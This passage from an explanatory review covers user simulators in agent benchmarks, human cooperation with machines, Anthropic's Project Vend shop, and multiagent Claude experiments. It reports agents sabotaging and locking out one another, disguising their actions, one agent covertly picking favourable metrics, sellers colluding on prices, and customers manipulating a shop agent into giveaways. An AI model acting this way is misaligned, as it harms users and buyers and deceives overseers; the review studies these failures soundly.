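Zhou and colleagues found that simulators mostly inflate an agent's success. Seshadri and colleagues found that they can both underestimate and overestimate it. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with US participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer, it succeeded in only 39.0% of conversations with people.

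The choice of tasks explains part of this. Zhou and colleagues used every task, and the agent could already do most of them. Seshadri and colleagues grouped tasks by how many of five simulated runs the agent had passed, from zero to five, and chose three from each group. This gave the hardest tasks far more weight than they have in the full benchmark, and a simulator can underestimate the agent by the most on hard tasks.

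Five runs are also too few to identify the hardest tasks reliably. If the agent's true success rate on a task with simulated customers is 30%, it will still fail all five runs with probability $0.7^5$, or about 17%. Some of the "0%" results were therefore probably bad luck, and the agent would have done better on those tasks in a second test, even with the same simulator. Some of the "100%" results were probably good luck. When the researchers repeated the runs with the less polite customer, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level, though the new prompt may account for some of those moves. Luck is a weaker explanation for the overestimate on moderate tasks, but that result comes from only three tasks. Zhou and colleagues reduced the effect of luck by using the average success rate across all their simulators to decide how difficult a task was.

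The human side of the comparison is also weak, because the participants were acting. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62% of the human failures and 40% of the simulated ones. Some of these human mistakes would happen in a real shop, where people leave things out and misunderstand questions, but others come from the experiment. For example, a participant can overlook the instruction to ask for the cheapest lamp, but someone who really wants the cheapest lamp is unlikely to forget it. Real customers might therefore get better results than these participants did. But they might also be angrier, change their minds, or want something that no policy covers.

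Zhou and colleagues tried to filter out careless acting by having a language model reject conversations in which the participant played the role badly. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. Such a filter removes people who were not trying, but it may also remove some of the confused customers the test most needs to include.

Both agents are now out of date, GPT-4o by more than two years. A better agent might be good at getting an order number from someone who answers in three words, which would shrink the gap between people and simulators. Or it might improve mainly with customers who behave like language models. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their study with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the ranking of five simulators stayed much the same, but they didn't test that agent with people.

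Despite these differences, both studies found that GPT-4o was two to three times as polite as people when it played the customer. A developer can reasonably use τ-bench to find out whether an agent misreads the returns policy, because the agent will misread it whoever is asking. The benchmark is much weaker evidence of how often real customers will get the help they need.

### Medical advice for the public

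An agent can also fail after giving the right answer, if the person doesn't act on it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, led from Oxford, that measured this with 1,298 people in the UK. Each person read up to two of ten medical scenarios, decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that might be responsible. Doctors had agreed on the correct answers beforehand. Three groups could consult a chatbot, and a control group could use whatever they normally would, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

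| Chatbot | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one when talking with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The chatbots also made no significant difference to whether people chose the right course of action.

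Conversations went wrong at two points. First, people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message described the problem only in part. Second, people had trouble recognising the right answer. The chatbots suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of which were correct, and participants were barely better than chance at choosing among them. The chatbots were also sensitive to wording. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

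Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a language model in place of each participant. The simulated patients did better than people, their results varied less, and their scores correlated only weakly with the human ones. The weak correlation is the most serious problem. A developer could subtract 20 points from scores that were always 20 points too high, but no such correction is possible if simulated patients do well in scenarios where people do badly. In that case, the developer will also look for the chatbot's weaknesses in the wrong scenarios.

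The three chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were healthy people imagining an illness, although they had written descriptions of the symptoms, which most patients lack. Their behaviour still matches what Zhou and colleagues saw in the shop. People give a little information at a time and don't know which detail matters, whereas a simulator tends to supply that detail early.

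### Training with simulated users

Simulators that make a test too easy may also teach an agent the wrong habits. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small language model as writing and chat assistants, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a model prompted to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages real people had sent to chatbots. In both cases, two other language models judged each conversation, and the assistant learned to raise their scores.

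The researchers then paired each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. The scores are out of 100.

| User in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing simulator | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing simulator | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator, from later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

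Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score by 20 points with that simulator, but by only 12 with the fine-tuned ones. The gain disappeared in a study with 283 people, who each worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns and chose between two assistants' replies at every turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58.1% of the time.

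Similarly, in Hanabi self-play, agents' scores with their training partners did not show that they would do poorly with unfamiliar partners. A developer who had tested the first assistant only with its own simulator would have reported that it worked very well. Cross-play between simulators did reveal the problem, at a small fraction of the cost of a human study.

Giving the role-playing simulator real opening messages and varied personalities improved the trained assistants' results on WildBench, a benchmark that language models grade with checklists. These assistants still scored below those trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Using a larger model as the simulator brought a significant improvement only when that model was fine-tuned. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage was greatest in creative writing and not statistically significant in mathematics and coding, where the quality of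 an answer depends less on understanding the user.

These results seem to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found that models tuned to imitate people made poor simulated customers. UserLM-8B, which scored badly in τ-bench, was trained on the same kind of chat records as Suh and colleagues' simulator. A possible explanation is that testing requires more precision than training. A test customer has to play one exact role, with the right order number and preferences, and spoils the test if it drifts from that role, while a training partner only has to expose the agent to the sort of thing people do. In Overcooked, partners that could hardly cook were useless as models of a good player but very useful to train with. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, for example by training an agent on τ-bench tasks with UserLM and then testing it with people.

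The study is limited because its assistant had only 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and had no tools to use or company policy to follow. Suh and colleagues also point out that a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant changes. Their records show how people reacted to older chatbots, and people may react differently to an assistant whose behavior has changed.

Most other recent studies did not include tests with people. *MIMESIS* (2026) built a simulator from human conversations and trained it to show 13 realistic behaviours at suitable moments. Agents trained with it in eight environments did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and this held for nine simulated users that neither group had met. This is good evidence that the agents did not just learn one simulator's quirks, but all nine could share the politeness and patience that distinguish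 language models from people. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) had the simulated user assess every reply itself and used those assessments as the training reward. This worked better than using an outside judge, but the evidence again comes from WildBench. However, the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that tests with people confirmed the gains from UserRL, a set of simulated users for training agents in tasks such as travel planning.

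The most detailed evidence of a gain that carried over to people comes from psychiatry. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to conduct a first interview with simulated patients, who revealed important facts only if the model built rapport and asked the right questions. Thirty-two psychiatrists then played patients in written conversations with the trained model and with the original, without knowing which was which. Fifteen other psychiatrists rated the transcripts. They gave the trained model the higher score in 76.7% of 60 matched pairs, and rated its list of possible diagnoses as appropriate in 68% of cases, compared with 33% for the original.

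The psychiatrists followed the same kind of script as the simulated patients, deciding at each turn whether the model had done enough to get the next piece of information, so the shift from simulated patients to psychiatrists was smaller than the shift to real patients would be. The largest improvements were in taking a history, such as asking about past illnesses and medication. Of the 18 skills, only fostering a relationship with the patient did not improve significantly.

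The trained model also took a median of 60 turns per interview, compared with 8 for the original, and one interview ran to 165. It may have learned that simulated patients never tire of questions. A psychiatrist in a study will probably answer all 60, but a patient in distress might stop early. Neither the simulation nor the human test measured how many patients would do so. Schmidgall and colleagues recommend further safeguards and supervision by clinicians before any trial with real patients. In a separate test with simulated patients designed to provoke mistakes, the trained model still underestimated the urgency of a safety risk in 12.9% of cases, down from 30.5% before training.

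## Do people treat an AI agent as they treat one another?

A developer can replace simulated customers with recordings of real ones, but most such recordings show people dealing with other people. Someone who knows that the other party is a machine may bargain harder, feel less guilty about cheating it, or make odd requests just to see what happens. An agent trained on the recordings then faces behaviour that they don't contain, even if it deals with the same people who were recorded.

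Researchers often study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each player gets 70 points if both cooperate and 30 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 100 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

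### Telling players that their partner is a bot

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) separated the effect of a partner's behaviour from the effect of believing that the partner is a person or a bot. The researchers recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. About half played with another person and half with a bot that ran S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes persistent defection. Within each half, the researchers told some players the truth about their partner and told the others the opposite.

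People cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% of the time with other people. But they cooperated less throughout the game when they believed their partner was a bot, whether or not it was. When the partner really was a bot, disclosing this lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which cancelled out the bots' advantage.

The label made no significant difference to the first move. In rounds 2 and 3, people who thought their partner was a bot cooperated less than others did in response to the same moves. The bots' behaviour changed too. S++ has a target payoff, which starts at the level of mutual cooperation and falls when its actual payoffs are lower. The target fell further when people knew they were playing a bot, which made S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation.

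The researchers told another 190 people that players tend to do better if they treat the bot like a human. These people behaved much like those who had not received the advice.

### Lower expectations or less guilt?

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to be selfish, or because they expect it to cooperate and feel free to take advantage of it. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested both explanations in nine experiments with almost 2,000 people in the United States. Each person played one game once, knowing whether the partner was a person or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same role, so it was a simple case of an agent that copies recorded human behavior.

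Besides the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, the first four experiments used three games:

- In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100, which leaves the first with nothing.
- Chicken is like the prisoner's dilemma, except that two defectors get nothing and a lone cooperator gets 20.
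- In Stag Hunt, two cooperators get 100 each. A defector always gets 50, and a lone cooperator gets nothing.

| Game and role | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
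| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant. The differences in behaviour appeared where a player could gain by defecting against a cooperative partner. The second player in the Trust game already knows that the first has cooperated, so the drop from 75% to 34% cannot be due to distrust. The result in Chicken also counts against distrust, because a player who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating. In Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a cooperator scores more than the partner but loses 50 points by doing so. The gap there was not significant, which suggests that people were not mainly trying to outdo the machine.

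In the Trust game, this could mislead an agent. Suppose an agent plays first and has learned from human records that 75% of second players share the points. Trusting them yields $0.75\times70=52.5$ points on average, more than the 30 it would get by ending the game at once. But if second players know that the agent is a machine, only 34% share, so trusting them yields $0.34\times70=23.8$ points and the agent would do better to end the game. Its estimate of how people treat one another is accurate, but trusting is the better choice only if more than $30/70$, or about 43%, of its own partners share.

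The ninth experiment used a new game in which the second player takes a risk purely for the first player's benefit. The first player can then split the reward equally or keep all of it. Of the people who reached this point, 43% split the reward when their partner was a person and 22% did when it was an AI. Those who kept everything felt significantly less guilty if the partner was an AI. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes the general pattern as one of unequal obligations, in which people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate but feel less bound to cooperate in return.

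These results are not equally strong. The gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken passed one-sided tests but would have narrowly missed the usual threshold in two-sided tests. The gap for second players in the Trust game was far too large to be chance. A more serious objection is that the AI had no use for its points, so someone who took 100 points from it may just have been reasoning sensibly. In four follow-up experiments, half of the players learned that the AI earned money for the institution it represented. They still exploited it in the Trust game, but in Chicken people cooperated more than before. An institution is also a fairly remote victim, and people might treat an agent differently if it were negotiating for a named person who would lose money.

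### The same games in Japan

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) gave the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma to 600 people in Japan. They translated the instructions, kept the pay similar, and compared the results with the American data. In the Trust game, 66% of second players shared with a person and 56% with an AI, but the difference was not significant. In the prisoner's dilemma, people in Japan cooperated almost equally often with both, at 41% and 42%.

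At a 56% sharing rate, trusting the second player is worth 39 points, so the agent that learned from human records would be right to trust people in Japan but wrong to trust people in the United States.

Guilt followed the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 6, people in Japan who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 in the United States. Americans who had exploited a person averaged 1.5. This supports the idea that weaker guilt leads to exploitation, but the evidence is only a correlation, and players rated their feelings after they chose.

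The study doesn't rule out that people in Japan sometimes exploit machines, because it had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one it observed. The difference between the countries was significant for second players in the Trust game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Players in both countries took part before ChatGPT existed, and most had probably never talked with a capable AI system.

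### Talking with the machine first

People in these experiments could not talk to their partners, but people can talk to most current agents. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) studied 234 people in laboratories at two British universities to test what difference conversation makes. Most played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2 and knew that it was an AI. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got nothing. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing.

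Without conversation, people cooperated in 49% of rounds. A single chat before the game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it only to 85%. People who chatted with a human partner before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI, though by the last three of the seven games the gap was no longer clearly different from zero. People who could talk to the AI therefore cooperated with it at least as much as with a person.

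This doesn't necessarily mean that they felt more concern for it. GPT-5.2 nearly always began by cooperating and responded to defection with defection. Against a partner that stops cooperating for good after the first defection, the expected totals are

$$\text{always cooperate: }\frac{30}{1-0.8}=150\qquad\text{always defect: }37+\frac{0.8\times17}{1-0.8}=105$$

A completely selfish player should therefore cooperate if he believes that the machine will too and that it will retaliate if he defects. But in the one-shot Trust game, a selfish second player has no reason to share. The incentive to cooperate was not enough by itself, since the group without conversation had the same payoffs and the researchers estimate that 40% of people in it always defected. Conversation may work mainly by convincing people that the machine will do what it says.

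People also seemed to play differently with a human partner than with the AI. The most common strategy with a human was tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, while the most common with the AI under the same rules was unconditional cooperation. But so few players defected that these strategies are hard to tell apart.

Each chat could last 120 seconds with the AI but only 40 with a person, and the two groups came from different universities. These differences, rather than whether the partner was human, may explain the 8-point gap. No group played with human partners without chatting, so the study cannot show whether conversation removed a bias against machines or whether these players had none to begin with. Finding out would require false labels like those Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used, but with a partner that can talk.

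Earlier evidence suggests that a machine need not be fluent for people to cooperate with it. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2018 study by Crandall and colleagues in which prewritten messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation between people and machines, to about the level seen between people. They also cite a review of 163 studies by Qin and colleagues, which found that people prefer an AI to a human when they think it is more capable and see no need for personal treatment, and are averse to AI otherwise. A person could therefore trust a machine's calculations more than a colleague's and still feel no duty to return its favours.

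### A shop run by Claude

Laboratory games offer two or three choices, so people have little opportunity to test a machine's limits. Customers of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office had much more opportunity to do so. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, put the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small fridge and some baskets in early 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. Its instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to "generate profits".

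Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees. Some asked for ordinary things, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and Claudius quickly found suppliers. One asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, which started a trend of requests for metal cubes. Employees also tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, for example by asking how to make harmful substances, but it refused.

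Asking for a discount worked far better. Claudius handed out numerous discount codes, lowered prices it had already quoted, and gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It also sold cubes at a loss. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but resumed them within days. But it did not take up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

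Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. An assistant usually does well by giving users what they ask for, but a shopkeeper also has to bargain with customers. This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic did not compare Claude with a model trained differently. Poor tools also contributed, and Claudius often quoted prices without checking what an item cost.

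Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers a later phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The agent could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and new instructions made it research prices and delivery times before quoting. Prices rose, waiting times became more realistic, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up the full price of an item, whereas a discount gave up only part of it. The executive agent turned down more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic says it shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

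The customers had also changed. Anthropic notes that employees had begun to tire of haggling, so some of the fall in discounts may be due to that rather than the new set-up. Some employees had moved on to other tricks. One claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the executive agent. Claudius accepted this, and after more persuasion announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive. Others tried to buy gold bars below the market price. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* found new ways to get things for free when Anthropic handed them the shop. The second version was much better with customers who dealt in good faith, but people could still fool it if they tried.

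The shop is the best field evidence here, but its customers were Anthropic staff, who test AI systems for a living and enjoyed playing with this one. A neighbourhood shop would have fewer pranksters, though perhaps more people who really wanted free goods. The project also had no human shopkeeper for comparison, so it can't show how much of this behaviour arose because the seller was a machine. Still, the same employees seem unlikely to have pressed a human colleague so persistently for a free tungsten cube.

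### Should an agent pass as human?

If people cooperate less with a partner they know to be a machine, hiding what it is might benefit both sides. In an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, players who cooperated more also tended to earn more. The researchers compare hiding a machine's identity to blind orchestra auditions, where a screen keeps the jury from judging musicians by their sex. But they also recognize that an agent can't ask someone for consent to pass as human without revealing that it isn't. People would instead have to agree in advance on a policy that allows such deception in some situations, and the researchers leave open whether any such policy could be ethical.

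The comparison with auditions is weak in one respect, because the jury knows that there is a screen, while a customer who takes a bot for a person doesn't know that anything is hidden. In *Nature Middle East* (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argues for "a right to know in most situations", or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He adds that dealing with another person has benefits that are hard to quantify and easy to lose in the pursuit of efficiency. Karpus and colleagues (2021) raise the practical objection that if people can never be sure whether they are dealing with a machine, they may start to treat other people as exploitatively as they treat machines.

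Disclosure may also reduce cooperation less than it did in the 2019 experiment, where the bot could not talk. The people who chatted with GPT-5.2 knew it was an AI and still cooperated in about 85% of rounds. A company whose agent can explain its intentions, keep to them and respond firmly to cheating may have little to gain from hiding that it is an AI. Disclosure could even help in some settings. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people may find it easier to give a bot negative feedback because they need not worry about its feelings.

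Whether or not a company tells people that its agent is an AI, it needs to test the agent under the same conditions. Diplodocus earned its high scores in the Diplomacy tournament among people who could not tell which player it was. If they had known, they might have felt less guilty about accepting its support and then attacking it, or might have joined forces against it.

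## What happens when agents share a workplace or market with other agents?

Anthropic added a second agent to its shop to restrain the first, but both ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Larger groups of agents now work on software together, sometimes with no manager among them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which Claude agents interacted, each with its own task and no authority over the others. Many of the problems came from habits that are useful when one agent serves one user.

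### Three agents, one program

In the most hostile of these experiments, three copies of one Claude model each had to rewrite the same Python program, part of a web service, in a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). Each copy worked from its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the program ran on a fourth. Nobody told the agents about one another. The researchers let them work for four hours and repeated this 120 times with each model.

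Every model soon treated the others' changes as deliberate interference. The agents sabotaged one another's work, grew more aggressive as the conflict continued, and sometimes disguised what they had done. A run could end in four ways:

- by force, when one agent shut the others out
- by withdrawal, when all but one gave up
- by truce, when all three agreed how to end the conflict
- with no settlement after four hours.

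With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, all but two or three runs (98%) ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled, with dozens unresolved when time ran out. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

The 98% truce figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because it includes some runs in which one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that a model's skill at tasks is separate from its ability to get along with others, and that a more skilful agent can do damage sooner.

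A coding agent with a single user should keep working when something blocks it. If a faulty process keeps undoing its changes, stopping that process is part of the job. In this experiment, somebody else's agent was undoing the changes, but from one machine the two are hard to tell apart because either way files change without explanation. Anthropic suspects that the older models did worse because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to achieve.

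In some sensible truces, the agents removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a person to step in. In several runs with Mythos 5, they instead compared the program's performance in each language and kept the version that performed best. In one of these runs, the Rust agent proposed measures that it expected Rust to win on, and reminded itself in its reasoning not to be seen choosing them for that purpose. The other two agents conceded and dropped their users' requests.

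*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary for people who build such systems, objects that this kind of truce solves the agents' problem but not the users'. The program could end up in only one language, so two of the three users were bound to be disappointed. But nobody asked the users whether they cared more about which language their staff could maintain than about which ran fastest.

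The commentary also points out that the researchers arranged the conflict and gave the agents the administrator rights that made lockouts possible. Those conditions rarely occur together in ordinary use. The percentages therefore apply to agents already in a conflict and can't be used to estimate how often agents get into one. Anthropic says behaviour it saw in a real deployment inspired the experiment, but does not describe the case.

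### Working on the same project

Agents did much better when they could help one another without having to rely on that help. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, other agents each searched alone in a part of the code that the researchers had chosen.

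With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. The group used 27 million tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes), or about 100,000 per flaw, while the independent agents used 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. However, roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to search. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable.

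The group's advantage therefore came largely from its freedom to search elsewhere, so the experiment can't show how much the forum itself contributed. The group's members did build tools and specialise, but the comparison would have been cleaner if the independent agents could also have chosen where to look. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so the group missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found.

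Writing a program together is harder because one agent's change can break another's. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a fantasy game played by typing commands in a web browser. The agents shared a code repository and proposed changes as pull requests, which took effect only once they were merged into the main version. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they merged very few. Many requests conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them.

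Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score. If $w_f$ is the proportion of file $f$ that an agent wrote, the definition amounts to

$$S=\frac{\sum_f w_f(1-w_f)}{\sum_f w_f}$$

An agent that wrote all of one file and a fifth of another would score $(0+0.2\times0.8)/1.2$, or about 0.13. A score of 0 means the agent never worked on a file with anyone else. The median agent scored low with every model except Sonnet 5, the only model with both shared files and a high rate of merging.

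An agent with one user can normally treat the whole project as its own, and nothing changes between steps unless the agent changes it. In a group, an agent can preserve that situation by reserving some files for itself. This prevents conflicting edits, but the agents' work still has to fit together. All the games the models made were bad, with baffling interfaces and no gentle way to learn them, but Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games and their need for human direction.

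The researchers also tried assigning roles, or naming one agent chief executive and telling the others to follow its instructions. Neither made much difference. *The Agents Called a Truce* argues that this executive was only a label in a prompt, without the power to cancel work or control a budget. This is a fair reason not to rule out managers. In the three-language experiment, a manager with the power to choose one language at the start would have prevented the conflict.

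### When every agent has the same idea

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and each had to name the code branch it would work on. Eighteen chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set topic, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

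People who use a single agent want this consistency. They don't want a customer-service agent to handle the same refund correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, and τ-bench penalises such variation by repeating each task. Consistency becomes a problem when many agents face the same choice at once and would do better to choose differently from one another. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* found the same weakness in small games, where copies were good at matching each other's actions but poor at taking different ones.

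Similarity also changes the size of failures without changing how often each agent fails. Suppose that each of $n$ agents has a probability $p$ of making a certain mistake. The average number of agents that make it is $np$, whether or not they tend to make it together. But the variance, which measures how widely the number swings around that average, is

$$np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two agents' mistakes. With 30 agents and a 10% chance of error, three agents err on average. If they err independently, the number is usually between one and five. If they are perfectly correlated, all 30 err one time in ten and none of them errs the rest of the time. A company that has only tested one agent knows $p$ but has no idea of $\rho$.

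Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs in a shared queue for a system that could handle only a limited number, and gave them no way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. Retrying takes a single agent little effort and is a sensible response to a busy system, but when all the agents retry, their requests keep the system busy.

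This was a single run that Anthropic chose as an illustration, so the ratio doesn't show what is typical. The operator can apply the usual remedy from ordinary software, limiting how often each program may send requests and making it wait longer after each refusal. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on a protocol, but says its success would depend on their instructions and on how readily the model collaborates.

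Talking did not always help the agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where they could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards.

### Matching prices

In the market experiment, the problem was agreement among the agents. Three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit, sold goods that each could buy wholesale for 10. The experiment was a Bertrand game, the standard economic model of sellers who compete on price. In its simplest form, all buyers go to the cheapest seller, so each seller has a reason to undercut the others until the price is close to cost.

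When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

Anthropic also calls this collusion, but matching prices alone don't prove it. Sellers with identical costs would also reach the same price if they competed hard, though that price would be close to 10. Anthropic's account doesn't give the deciding figure, which is how far the matched price stayed above cost. The result with the private channel is much stronger evidence of collusion because the agents put their agreement in writing.

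An assistant usually does its job well by looking for an arrangement that everyone in the conversation can accept, but here the buyers were not in the conversation. Each agent was also following its instruction to make money, so testing one seller against a fixed market might not have revealed a problem.

The pricing algorithms that Eschenbaum and colleagues studied no longer kept prices high when paired with algorithms they hadn't trained with, because each original pair had learned over a long training period how to punish each other's price cuts. The Claude agents could instead propose a minimum price in plain English. This suggests that language models might collude with unfamiliar sellers more easily than those algorithms did. But all the sellers were Claude models, so the experiment didn't test whether they would reach the same agreement with an agent built on another company's model.

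### Whom to believe

Agents that share work also have to decide which reports to trust. In another experiment, a listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't see. It relied on overlapping reports from four scouts, which were simple scripts rather than language models. Each reported part of the truth. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decision, and nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable.

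The researchers compared the listener with two simple rules. One trusts every report, and the other has perfect knowledge of who is lying. If these score $A_0$ and $A_1$, and the listener scores $A$, then

$$\frac{A-A_0}{A_1-A_0}$$

is the share of the possible improvement that the listener achieved. Newer models achieved more of it. When the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its route choices correctly, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

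An agent that works for one person should usually accept the information it is given. A user who uploads a price list wants an answer based on that list and doesn't want the agent to investigate whether it is genuine. When an agent works among other agents, some of its information comes from parties with reasons to mislead it. The scripted liar was a fairly easy opponent, though, because it lied at the same rate throughout and had no accomplice. A real deceiver could tell the truth whenever the other agents were able to check.

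The opposite problem appeared when one agent was right and the group was wrong. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates or properties. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and only individual members knew the information that should have decided the matter. After a discussion, each agent voted. Anthropic ran 400 such discussions with each model.

| Who decided | Chose the better option |
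|---|---|
| One agent with all the facts | Nearly 100% |
| Four Mythos 5 agents | About 85% |
| Four agents of any other model tested | 17–36% |

Most of these groups did worse than the 50% expected from chance. The single-agent results show that the agents could understand the evidence, but in groups the deciding facts either didn't come up in time or didn't change enough votes. Psychologists have found the same thing in groups of people, who tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

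An agent working alone with a user rarely has to insist on anything, because it has all the evidence, and if the user seems to have made a decision, going along with it is often right. In a group, an agent may be the only one that has a particular fact. It then has to recognise this and keep raising the fact after the others have agreed on something else.

Making agents more suspicious in general would not fix both weaknesses. It would help against the lying scout, but it would also make a group more likely to dismiss the one member who knows better. Anthropic argues that trust has to depend on circumstances. People have courts, reputations and peer review to help them decide whom to trust, but an agent usually has no reputation to lose and works with peers who don't remember it.

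All the language-model agents in these experiments were Claude models, and agents in the same group usually had nearly the same instructions and no history of their own. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more in their behavior, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude, but still to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation. That variety would probably lead to fewer identical mistakes, but it could also cause more clashes between different ways of working, as may have happened in the mixed teams that played ALEM.

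### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied six agents in a setting closer to an office. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools, a lasting memory and messaging services. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could use email and the chat service Discord, run commands, and edit its own instructions. Each had an owner, the person in charge of it. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with the agents and were encouraged to try to break them.

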